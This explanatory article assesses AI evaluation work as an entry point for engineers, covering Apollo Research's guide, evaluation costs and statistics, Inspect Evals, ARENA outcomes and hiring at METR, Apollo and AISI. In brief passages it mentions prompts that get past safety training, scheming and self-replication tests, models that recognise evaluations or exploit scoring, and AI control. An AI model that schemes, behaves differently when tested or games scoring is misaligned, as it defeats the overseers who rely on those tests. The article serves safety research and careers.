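# Whether evaluation work is a good entry point into AI safety for engineers

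## Apollo Research's 2024 guide and the case for starting with evaluations

AI safety is the field of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their makers did not intend. The usual advice for software engineers who want to enter the field is to start with evaluations. An evaluation, or eval, is a systematic measurement of some property of an AI system, such as how well a language model repairs faulty code or how often it deceives a user when deception would help it finish a task.

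Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals*, published on 8 January 2024, is an early and detailed statement of this advice. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, led the writing. He distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something, from propensity evaluations (he calls them "alignment evaluations"), which test whether it tends to do it when it can. The results can differ, since a model might be able to help create a pandemic virus but never do so in practice.

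Evaluators also differ in their methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, likens it to a student's exam. Red-teaming is an active search for a harmful capability or behaviour, to show that it exists. To test whether a model manipulates people, a red-teamer tries many prompts to see whether any of them makes it do so, while a benchmark estimates how often it would do so in realistic conversations. Hobbhahn advises people who design benchmarks to interact with the model as little as possible, so that they do not fit the test to one model's quirks.

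Three organisations outside the AI companies are prominent in this work. METR, an American non-profit, began by testing whether an AI agent (a language model with tools, running in a loop) could keep itself running on a cloud server, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself. Apollo Research, in London, concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and says its mission is an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI who thinks evaluation work as a whole is harmful concedes that evaluations have become "a go-to project" for people worried about human extinction.

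These groups often build more than a benchmark. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder explained that her team works backwards from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause harm, and then asks how much assurance a test result provides. Barnes said that a benchmark is usually just a dataset, whereas METR thinks in terms of a protocol. An engineer can build a dataset and a scoring script alone in a few evenings, but deciding what a score implies about danger takes a different kind of judgement.

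### What the guide recommends

Hobbhahn argues that evaluations suit newcomers because the field is young. In early 2024, evaluators still had many basic techniques to develop, and the work required less background knowledge than many other fields, so a beginner could contribute something meaningful very soon. He describes a typical project as alternating between conceptual work (deciding what to measure and which experiment would give strong evidence about it) and execution (writing the code, running it on several models, analysing the results and writing them up). Many of the open questions in a young field are conceptually simple, so progress depends mostly on getting simple or moderately complex tasks done quickly, which working engineers are good at.

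Hobbhahn's first skill is steering language models, or getting them to do specific things. Prompting takes the least effort, and it includes writing prompts that get past a model's safety training. Evaluators also need fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, because a malicious actor would probably fine-tune a model rather than only prompt it. Some behaviour calls for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards. The last steering skill is scaffolding, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. Hobbhahn adds that much of an evaluator's knowledge is a "feeling for the model", which comes from hours of playing with one and which his team found hard to write down or pass on.

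Evaluation work uses ordinary software engineering to build scaffolding, task interfaces, databases and tools for colleagues. Hobbhahn also wants generalists who are ready to learn a new technique and apply it the same week.

Most engineers are less familiar with the scientific mindset Hobbhahn asks for. Most evaluation results have several possible explanations, and the evaluator has to keep these in mind and design experiments that distinguish between them. A benchmark also stops measuring a quantity well once people treat it as the only measure of that quantity. Hobbhahn thinks people learn this mindset by doing research, ideally under someone experienced, and he suggests thesis projects, mentoring programmes such as MATS and possibly a PhD. Someone without a supervisor can reproduce or extend existing work.

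He describes two career paths and expects people to move between them. Engineers at the software end of the engineering path build and improve tools for a team's scientists and manage data and computing resources. Those nearer the research end help design and set up experiments. The research path requires nearly all of the same engineering skills, with less emphasis on software design. It also requires deeper skill in experimental design, a view of which experiments matter and why, and the ability to write for colleagues, regulators and the public.

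For getting started, Hobbhahn offers a six-step recipe under the motto "Just measure something and iterate". Suppose an engineer wonders how readily a model drops a correct answer when the user objects (the example is an illustration and does not come from the guide):

1. Pick a quantity that seems worth understanding. Here it is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.
2. Play with the model to find crude ways of measuring it. The engineer asks a dozen factual questions in a chat window and pushes back on each answer.
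3. Formalise the procedure and test more rigorously, with a few hundred questions, a fixed wording for the objection and a script that does the scoring.
4. Identify the weaknesses. Perhaps some questions were ambiguous, and the model was right to reconsider.
5. Refine and extend the test, for example with a control group of wrong answers that the model ought to abandon.
6. Repeat until the evaluation is sound and usable.

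The alternative is to learn prompting, fine-tuning and agent-building first, without a particular evaluation in mind. Hobbhahn accepts this for people very new to programming or machine learning, but he strongly recommends starting with the project. He considers it the fastest way to improve, and people learn from it how skilled they are and whether they enjoy the work. A mentor raises the odds of success, though he insists that good work is possible without one.

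Apollo has revised the page since 2024. The original version named two software packages, Langchain and OpenAI's evals framework, and described both as being at an early stage. The current version lists Inspect, the open-source framework AISI maintains, first and marks OpenAI's as no longer supported. Apollo's advice on agents has also shifted. In the guide, Hobbhahn urged readers to study agents in detail. Apollo Research's later *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* still treats understanding how agents work as important, but advises most evaluators, especially individuals, not to spend long improving their own scaffolding. Apollo's reasons are that the best public agent is good enough and that the AI companies probably have better ones.

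### The guide's own reservations

Hobbhahn acknowledges that evaluations do not make a model safer by themselves, just as testing for a virus does not cure anyone. They help only when people act on the results, for example under responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies tie safeguards to the capabilities they measure.

Behavioural tests also cover only a small part of the inputs a model might receive. Hobbhahn compares them to psychology, which supports some inferences about the brain but is less precise than looking inside it. He would use evaluations to reduce great uncertainty, but would not rely on them alone to claim with high confidence that a model is safe.

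The remaining caveats are more relevant to career advice. Hobbhahn calls his recommendations a current best guess that might change quickly, and he expects specialised skills to matter more as the field matures. He also allows that the most important evidence could come from a few experiments that address exactly the right question, chosen after weeks or months of thought. His argument therefore applies only for a limited time. Evaluations were easy to enter because many simple questions were still open, and fewer remain as newcomers answer them.

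### Five premises

People who recommend evaluations to engineers tend to run several claims together. Written out, the case has five premises:

1. An engineer needs little background in machine learning or safety research to begin.
2. The work needs little compute.
3. Ordinary software engineering skills transfer to it.
4. A newcomer's early work is useful to others.
5. Jobs exist for people who do it well.

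In the guide, Hobbhahn argues that evaluation work requires little background knowledge, that engineering skill is valuable in it, and that newcomers can make useful contributions early. He outlines possible careers but doesn't discuss how many vacancies there are. He doesn't argue that evaluations need little compute, and his list of helpful skills includes running fine-tuning jobs in parallel on GPUs, the specialised chips that models run on.

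The claim that evaluation work needs less compute comes from other people, some of them writing about PhDs. In the discussion under *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, one researcher says access to compute matters less for red-teaming and creating benchmarks, because academic labs can run a frontier model or fine-tune it lightly. The same researcher recalls often dropping ideas for lack of compute. Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, says new benchmarks and stress tests do not require frontier-scale training runs. The team behind the mathematics benchmark AI4Math says in *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs* that small groups can contribute "even with modest budgets".

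The two PhD discussions compare the cost of evaluations with the cost of training a frontier model, which makes almost anything look cheap. They are also about university labs, not an engineer paying alone. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports agent evaluations costing tens of thousands of dollars.

A former iOS engineer reports in *Fit testing AI benchmarking* that adding a benchmark to Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made evaluations, resembled their old job more than anything else they tried during a career change. This is some first-hand evidence that engineering skills transfer, though it comes from one person's experience of one small project.

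Apollo Research made its fullest argument for more evaluation work in *The Evals Gap* (2024), published ten months after the guide. It warned that governments and AI developers were basing high-stakes decisions on too few good evaluations, most of which only spot-check the risk in question, and asked funders to support evaluation builders of every kind, including individual researchers. One of its examples is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems drawn from real software projects. A significant number turned out to be underspecified or unsolvable, which made the reported scores misleading, and fixing this required many skilled software engineers to check problems by hand. Apollo also estimated that one suite of high-quality evaluations can occupy a small research team full-time for several months, so beginners can't necessarily fill the shortage.

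Hobbhahn has since tried to make the field easier to enter. In a later post, *Which evals resources would be good?*, he announced "a serious effort to create a bigger evals field" and wrote that joining it should ideally be as simple as logging into Netflix. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* followed, with ideas that a newcomer could carry out in days or weeks. In it, he suggests that building an evaluation for a capability named in a company's safety framework is hard but potentially the fastest way to demonstrate competence to an employer. Hobbhahn has first-hand knowledge of the work, but he also runs an organisation that recruits evaluators, so he gains from a larger supply of them.

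Arguments for starting with evaluations usually assert only briefly that jobs are available. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* describes evaluation skills as "highly desired", and Apollo announced at the end of 2025, in *Apollo Research (AI Safety evals) is hiring*, that it was recruiting across all its teams. Neither gives the number of applicants.

### The advice in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, gave a broader version of this advice to experienced software engineers. It said they could contribute without deep expertise in machine learning, by scaling up experiments, building tools for researchers or joining the research directly. Evaluations come up throughout BlueDot's advice, but the work differs from what Hobbhahn recommends because somebody else has usually decided what to measure. An engineer might find out why an evaluation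 run failed overnight, add automatic retries, build a dashboard of failed samples, or take an open issue from Inspect Evals and implement the benchmark. BlueDot ended by telling engineers to start applying, since many organisations wanted them even where they had posted no roles.

Li-Lian Ang, who writes for BlueDot, wrote a guide to finishing a first project in under a week. She considers evaluation papers among the more feasible to replicate from scratch because they don't require deep machine-learning expertise. To help with costs, she suggests rented GPUs and small grants.

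BlueDot's post for engineers is not fully independent of Apollo's guide. Its writer came from outside both engineering and safety research, relied on other people's experience, and thanked Alexander Meinke and Rusheb Shah, who had both commented on Hobbhahn's draft. The agreement between the two texts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

Isabel Dahlgren's *Should we all be doing evals?* made a similar recommendation in early 2026, for a different reason. Dahlgren believes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems increasingly speed up their own development, is already under way, so she thinks safety work should centre on evaluations of language models. Researchers can now study real systems to find out how far a current model schemes, or how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. She considers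 theoretical work, and even the search for new empirical methods, riskier. She thinks a benchmarking paper is informative whatever the result, and that the best contribution may simply be "doing API calls" (sending prompts to a model through its developer's interface) and reporting honestly what comes back.

Unlike Hobbhahn's argument, hers would hold even if evaluations were a hard field to enter. But it assumes that the benchmark measures what it is named for. Hobbhahn's warning about multiple interpretations applies here, because a badly designed test can make readers more confident without informing them any better.

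Apollo's texts still reach beginners. With minimal experience and about three days of reading, shihee (2026) surveyed the field in *Write Down the Problem*, recommended Hobbhahn's and Apollo's writing to other newcomers, and judged that a lack of engineering effort was holding much of the work back. BlueDot Impact has meanwhile changed its emphasis. In *About this blog*, it now tells entrants to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs, and on 11 November 2026 it published Ang's post *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*. An engineer who takes that advice would choose evaluations mainly because something specific about AI systems needs measuring, and secondarily because the work is easy to enter.

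## What a first evaluation project costs and teaches

An engineer working alone usually reaches a model through its developer's interface and pays by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Developers charge one price for the tokens they receive and a higher one for the tokens the model writes, so the bill for a project is:

cost = tasks × repeats × models × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

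Running 200 questions five times on each of three models takes 3,000 calls. If each call uses 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the total is 3 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input costs $9 and the output $22.50, or about $32 in all. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and developers bill that reasoning as output. At 5,000 output tokens per answer, the same test costs $234.

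Agents are much more expensive to evaluate, because an agent sends its accumulated history back to the model at every step. Suppose an evaluation has 100 long tasks, again with five repeats and three models, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens of input and 50,000 of output. The 1,500 attempts would cost $9,000 for input and $1,125 for output, or about $10,000 in total. Developers give a discount on text the model has recently processed. If nine-tenths of the input qualified and cost a tenth of the usual price, the bill would fall to about $2,800.

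Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). That is less than $2 a run, but few engineers could pay the total themselves. Evaluations that use question sets need little compute, but long agent evaluations usually need much more.

Hardware is rarely the obstacle to a first evaluation project. According to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the current release of UK AISI's Inspect Evals collection, most of the evaluations run with half a gigabyte of free memory. Some that run inside containers (isolated software environments) need up to 32 gigabytes, and 100 gigabytes of free disk space should be enough for the whole collection.

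Engineers can also keep costs down while they are still fixing bugs. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends using a fast, cheap model for early testing and running a few samples before any full run. Saving money on the final measurement is riskier. UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit on how much compute an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast frontier AI appears to improve. An engineer who stops each attempt early to save money may therefore get a result that reflects the budget rather than the agent's capability.

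### How much a cheap score can show

Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the kind the engineer cares about, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 7 points, so the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be from 53% to 67%.

Repeats help less than a beginner might expect, because they average out the model's inconsistency in answering the same question but add no new questions. If a third of the variation in this example came from that inconsistency and the rest from some questions being harder than others, five repeats would reduce the margin from 6.8 points to 5.8, and no number of repeats could bring it below 5.5. For the same money, the engineer could ask 1,000 different questions once each and get a margin of 3 points,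 but someone would first have to write 800 more questions.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a way to choose how many times to repeat each question. The evaluator runs 100 random questions ten times each, then computes the average variance within a question and the variance between the questions' mean scores. Further repeats add little once the within-question variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the between-question variance.

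They also recommend comparing models question by question. If a second model scores 66% on the same 200 questions, treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of about 9 points on the difference, so the six-point lead could easily be chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 20 questions, and the second model is right on 16 of them. A paired calculation, which uses the difference on each question, has a margin of about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish the models. This calculation requires no additional data.

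The account by Abbas and colleagues, who helped run Inspect Evals, shows how cost limits rigour even in an organised project. Contributors who added a published benchmark had to match its reported results to within 5%. To save money, they often ran only a random subset, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data. With 100 questions, the margin of error around a 60% score is almost 10 points, so a correct implementation could fail the check by chance and a faulty one could pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the limits add noise and risk missing rare but important cases.

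None of these margins account for a broken test. If a tool in an agent's environment doesn't work, the model's score drops no matter how many tasks the evaluator runs. Inspect Evals' reviewers therefore read the logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks, and to catch models that score highly by exploiting the scoring.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on agent transcripts than on chats. The experiment didn't establish that models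 act differently when they recognise a test. Still, the result is especially a problem for propensity evaluations. An engineer who finds that a model never deceives users in 200 artificial scenarios has learned less if the model could tell they were artificial. Models have become much more capable since 2025, so they may now be better at recognising tests.

### Inspect Evals as a way in

For two years, Inspect Evals offered newcomers a project that avoided many of these design problems, because someone else had already chosen the questions and published results to check against. AISI founded the collection in 2024 with London's Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. When it launched publicly that November, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* asked for new evaluations and reported that the project had already accepted work from more than a dozen users.

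Arcadia maintained the collection under contract to AISI and ran five-week cohorts of volunteers, each with one technical project manager for five to ten engineers. A volunteer spent the first week on induction and then wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, scoring and verification, which the manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed. Volunteers then wrote the code, went through further reviews, and worked in pairs to check each other's results. This is close to how a software team works, and it gave beginners free feedback from experienced people.

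The work sometimes led to longer involvement. Matt Fisher, an engineer with 20 years' experience, started as a volunteer in July 2024 and by January 2025 was the project's main senior engineer, on a paid contract. Another engineer, described in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, spent seven months on Inspect and its related projects instead of the planned two. The maintainers accepted 56 of this engineer's contributions, 25 of them to Inspect Evals, but afterwards the engineer was still looking for long-term funding. Both accounts come from funding requests, which are unlikely to include volunteers who gave up.

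Declan McKenna, the former iOS engineer whose experience supports the claim that software skills transfer, took on a project of this kind in February 2026. CaML, which builds benchmarks of how AI systems regard animals, wanted its test of moral reasoning under uncertainty added to Inspect Evals. McKenna finished within three weeks, working in Python instead of Swift and using the coding agent Claude Code for the first time. McKenna considered it the most promising of several career experiments in terms of ability, but suspected that creating a benchmark is one of the easier jobs in the field and was unsure how much good it does.

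Jay Bailey, the maintainer who had reviewed the code, replied that the project's developers worked remotely, so McKenna wouldn't need to move to London. He also said a restructuring had left hiring uncertain. He suggested judging whether a benchmark helps by asking, before publishing it, whether it would be acceptable for AI companies to train their models to score well on it.

McKenna's earlier preparation included a three-week introductory programme in Oxford, where McKenna was often the weaker partner in pair programming, and four weeks on the fundamentals of machine learning. McKenna had also applied to half a dozen fellowships and courses. The two fellowships for which McKenna knew the numbers accepted 20 of 140 applicants and 15 of 170. A small open-source project appealed largely because McKenna didn't have to compete for a place.

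That route has since narrowed. Even useful work from a beginner takes up an experienced engineer's time, and the maintainers were short of time well before they changed the rules. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most contributions and bug reports promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45.

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. It already had more than 120 evaluations, and its *About the Register* explains that keeping them all reliable and compatible in one package had become unsustainable. Evaluations have to stay stable for their results to be reproducible, but fixing the versions of all the software they rely on created conflicts between them. Thorough checks on each submission were also slow and discouraged contributors.

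By the 25 September release of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the project had adopted a stricter rule and was accepting code changes of any kind only from contributors it had approved in advance. The technical guide, which the maintainers revised after the May change, still welcomes bug fixes from outsiders, so the rule probably dates from the summer. The notice doesn't include a reason. Other open-source projects have made similar moves. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), GitHub mentions some that now work by invitation only and warns that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

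Outsiders can still report faults in existing evaluations and upload logs that demonstrate them. They can also build an evaluation in their own public repository and add it to a register, which lists it in the project's documentation. Inspect Evals requires only that the code installs properly and uses Inspect in the standard way, and that the listing points to a fixed version. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains the collection, provides a template.

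The register is more open to original ideas than the old system, which generally rejected evaluations designed by individuals unless they had been published or used elsewhere. But newcomers no longer get most of the detailed human review that made contributing educational. A listing is also weaker evidence of skill than accepted code was, because most quality checks no longer block a submission.

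### What happened to ARENA's participants

Courses are the main alternative to learning alone. ARENA, a programme of about five weeks in London that teaches the technical skills used in AI safety, added a week on evaluations in autumn 2024. Participants learn to turn a threat model into a test, generate questions with a language model, and build agents and evaluations in Inspect. ARENA has published results for several cohorts since then, including these three:

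| Cohort | Applications | Participants at the end | Full-time AI safety job confirmed | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

ARENA collected these figures at the end of each course, so they don't show where participants were working a year later. They are even weaker evidence of whether the course helped. In 2026, ARENA noted that all six people with confirmed jobs had received their offers before the course began. Six of the 19 still looking were already in a hiring process, and two of those six attributed this directly to attending. Evaluations fill only one week of the programme, so the outcomes can't be credited to evaluation training in particular.

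Career-changing engineers have also become rarer on the ARENA course. In 2024, ten of the 33 participants had more than four years' experience as software engineers. In autumn 2025, six of 27 had more than one year, and in 2026 only four of 26 did. Twelve of the 2026 participants had or were working towards doctorates, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

The surveys suggest that the basics of evaluation are quick to learn. In 2026, participants estimated that they would have needed 1.3 weeks to learn the evaluations material on their own, compared with 2.4 weeks for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and 3.3 for reinforcement learning. Estimates for evaluations were similarly low in 2024 and 2025. Participants' average confidence in the subject rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, the highest final score of any technical week. Yet only one of the 26 chose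 it as their favourite part of the curriculum, and some thought they could have learned much of it independently. Because the basics take so little time to learn, knowing them does little to set an applicant apart.

### What coding agents now do

Coding agents now do part of the work that beginners used to do. The Generality Labs template includes instructions for a coding agent to implement an evaluation from scratch. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* covers other jobs for agents, such as reviewing whether a test is valid, checking transcripts and reporting the results. With a plugin for UK AISI's *Inspect*, coding agents can monitor evaluations while they run, read the logs and analyse the results. Engineers can now largely hand to an agent much of the work that BlueDot suggested to them in 2025, such as investigating failed runs or implementing a published benchmark.

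AI also does some of the reviewing. When someone submits a new evaluation to the register, automated checks confirm that the repository is public and the listing is complete. Anthropic's model Claude then checks whether the evaluation can run, the description matches the code, and the code contains anything malicious. A human maintainer can overrule Claude.

The Inspect Evals maintainers don't think agents should work alone yet. They say current agents perform best in "centaur" mode, in which a person and an AI combine their strengths, though this could change. A person must review and test all AI-written production code before submitting it, and must personally write any replies to human reviewers. In the project's own workflows, the agent records anything it is unsure about in a separate file for a person to check.

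An engineer starting now spends less time writing scoring scripts and more time on doubts such as whether a question has two defensible answers or whether a model failed because of a broken tool. Courses have not fully caught up with this change. ARENA's 2026 participants asked for more teaching on agentic coding, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance.

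## Hiring at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR, Apollo and AISI all advertised engineering jobs that did not require a research record. Most were for people who had already built or run substantial software systems. An engineer with several years of such experience was a realistic candidate for these, but few of the jobs suited someone whose main evidence of skill was a small evaluation project.

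### Engineering jobs without a research record

METR's Evaluation Execution team runs the organisation's tests on new models. Its engineers connect a model to METR's scaffolding, run it on the tasks, check the transcripts for faults and explain the results to regulators and AI companies. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* (2026) requires strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail. It lists research taste, including a sense of which analyses are worth running, only as a bonus. The job pays $286,000 to $503,000, and METR wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week.

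METR's recruiting moved towards engineers during 2026. In March, its posting *Member of Technical Staff, Research* described three research streams and offered $250,000 to $450,000. By June, METR (2026) had merged its researcher vacancies into one posting and was hiring mainly for Evaluation Execution, where engineering and getting experiments done matter more than research science. It still wanted people who had led large projects from idea to delivery and who knew how frontier machine-learning research tends to succeed or fail. A separate job running METR's cloud systems required at least eight years of professional experience with cloud infrastructure, but familiarity with AI safety was optional.

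Apollo Research advertised a comparable job, *Evaluations Engineer* (2025), on 24 November 2025, with an application deadline of 3 January 2026. The engineer would run "evaluation campaigns", or rounds of tests on models that AI companies have not yet released, and automate as much of the process as possible. Apollo expected a campaign every couple of weeks. In December it also advertised for a *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2025), whose example projects included a tool for quickly investigating thousands of agent runs. Apollo offered £100,000 to £200,000 for the evaluations job and the same range plus equity for the backend one.

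The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the most accessible vacancy of the three. Its June 2026 *Software Engineer* advert was open to every level from junior to staff engineer, a rank above senior. The job was in the Core Technology team, which builds Inspect and the systems that run AISI's evaluations at scale. AISI selected for skill in production coding, Python, communication and teamwork, and promised coaching from managers and technical leads. Experience running language models could help but was not essential.

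That same month, AISI advertised for a *Research Engineer* on its Societal Impacts team, which studies harms such as AI-enabled crime and damage to psychological wellbeing. Applicants needed good Python, enough machine learning to follow recent papers, and experience in data engineering, machine-learning engineering or full-stack web development. They also needed a demonstrable interest in the societal effects of AI and experience on a collaborative research team. A web developer who met the other requirements could therefore qualify without having published anything.

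### Jobs that need a research record

Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), which had a deadline of 31 October 2025, set a high bar without requiring formal credentials. Apollo welcomed self-taught candidates and required no industry experience, but it wanted people who had designed and run experiments related to scheming, evaluations or AI control (measures to prevent harm even from a model that is scheming). They also had to write excellent scientific prose and know how to rule out alternative explanations of a result. Independent research counted, so a serious personal project could replace a degree or a previous job.

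Apollo told these applicants to prepare with hands-on evaluation projects like those suggested in Hobbhahn's starter guide, such as building agent evaluations in Inspect. It said the technical interviews would resemble the job and would not include the general coding puzzles common in software hiring. The guide is therefore useful preparation for Apollo's interviews. This is weaker evidence that it helps with other employers' interviews, because Apollo both wrote the guide and designed its own interviews.

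Apollo's separate job for people with a research record had an advertised salary of £100,000 to £200,000, the same range as for its evaluations engineers.

By October 2026, Apollo had made its expectations of researchers and engineers more explicit. Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* requires researchers to have direct experience relevant to scheming, deception, AI control or model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a particular fault). Engineers need to have worked on real production systems "rather than academic scripting". Apollo expects everyone to use coding agents daily and complete projects without close oversight. A test of a few hundred questions could support a research application if the experiment were unusually good, but it wouldn't demonstrate production engineering.

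At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the requirements for a research engineer depend heavily on the team. The Misuse Red Team's advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, was for work on breaking safeguards against model misuse. AISI gave peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning venues as one example of relevant experience, but did not expect any applicant to have everything on its list. The team was open to hires from junior to principal level.

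The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted blog posts and other public work, as well as papers, from applicants to its Model Transparency team, which studies whether evaluations remain reliable as models become harder to monitor. Engineers applying for that team's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post also needed experience of working with language models at scale and of supporting researchers. In a more general hiring campaign in spring 2026, AISI required experience of running machine-learning experiments at scale for its *Research Engineer, AISI* post, but AI safety research was only desirable.

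METR's contract work falls between engineering and research. In August 2026, METR advertised a remote role, *Task Development Engineer*, writing difficult tasks for models and checking that existing ones are solvable and correctly specified. It wanted several years of software engineering and experience building hard evaluations, preferably for agents. Evaluation projects count most directly for this job, but METR's examples of suitable experience included benchmarks as large as SWE-bench Verified.

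| Employer and role | Date | Advertised pay | Main experience sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Evaluation Execution | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | Strong software engineering |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | June 2026 | $286,000–$429,000 | Eight years with cloud systems |
| Apollo, research scientist or engineer | October 2025 | £100,000–£200,000 | Empirical research, including independent work |
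| AISI, Core Technology | June 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Production code, from junior level up |
| AISI, Societal Impacts | June 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Python, plus data, machine learning or web development |
| AISI, Model Transparency | June 2026 | £85,000–£95,000 expected | Public track record; language models at scale for engineers |
| AISI, Misuse Red Team | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Language-model research; publications help |

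### Harder tasks at METR

METR's best-known measure, Time Horizon, expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. The usual figure is the task length at which the agent's success rate is 50%. METR estimates it by running agents on tasks of many lengths. If an agent succeeds at almost all of them, including the longest, METR can't tell from the results where its success rate falls to 50%. Evaluators call this saturation, and METR reported in 2026 that Time Horizon was close to it. METR expected to be running a successor, Time Horizon 2.0, within the following 6 to 18 months.

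Longer tasks cost more to write and check, and someone also has to measure how long they take people. Suppose METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 new tasks, at an illustrative $100 an hour. The attempts would cost $15,000 if each took an hour, but $600,000 if each took 40 hours. A fault in the instructions for a longer task would also waste far more time. This helps explain why METR asks its task writers for years of experience on complex codebases.

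METR has also begun to test models' propensities and their monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can detect what a model is doing. It spent three months of 2026 on a risk assessment covering several AI companies, and it wants to run evaluations fast and reliably enough for regulators to give those evaluations a formal role. Much of that work involves scaling, which suits engineers who have kept large systems running.

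### Pay, clearance and selection

METR pays far more than the two British employers. Apollo's £200,000 maximum, which it converted to about $270,000 in 2025, is less than the bottom of METR's range. AISI has five levels for technical staff, from £65,000–£75,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7. It also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, but base salary excludes the "technical allowance" that makes up a large part of the total. On the lowest base salary in the autumn adverts, £40,850, the contribution is about £11,800. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite these lower salaries.

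Nationality and residence matter most at the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor visas, but individual jobs can be much stricter. Its spring campaign for research engineers offered no visa sponsorship, and its autumn vacancy for an engineer on chemical and biological risks, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, was open only to UK nationals. The autumn job required no research record, but the successful candidate had to pass Security Clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for five years. AISI might also require Developed Vetting, a higher level that typically needs about ten years' residence. The careers page gives two years or more as the usual minimum for Security Clearance, so applicants should rely on the advert for the particular job.

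Some AISI posts are also temporary. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI may appoint a limited number of specialists without the usual open competition, as long as it interviews them on technical and behavioural grounds. The commission describes such exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month temporary appointment for AISI's head of testing. An engineer leaving a permanent job should ask which terms apply.

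All three employers test applicants on practical work:

- **METR** uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that usually lasts about two days. In METR's *Careers*, it promises to pay for the tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions.
- **Apollo** holds a 30-minute call, sets a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, and then usually conducts three one-hour interviews and a final hour with its leadership. That comes to about seven hours, excluding preparation.
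- **AISI** asks for a CV and a short statement, followed by one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, including one with its leadership.

Their careers pages don't give numbers of applicants or offers, so a candidate cannot work out an acceptance rate from them.

### Openings in autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, but only four were vacancies. These were for an engineering lead, a workstream lead, a senior engineer on chemical and biological risks, and a research engineer or scientist to red-team models for alignment problems. The other four were expressions of interest, which put people on file without offering a job.

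The Core Technology team, which had been recruiting junior engineers in June, was by then accepting only expressions of interest. So was the team that evaluates hacking and autonomous abilities. In *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) invited engineers of all levels to express interest but said it would contact them only if a suitable role arose. A November copy of AISI's careers page showed no open technical research roles but did list a workplace technology engineer role supporting the institute's own operations.

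METR also accepts general expressions of interest. It warns that it may not review them for some time and might get in touch as much as a year later, and it advises anyone who wants to work there now to apply for a specific vacancy. Besides the task-writing contract, METR was advertising for a security engineer in August.

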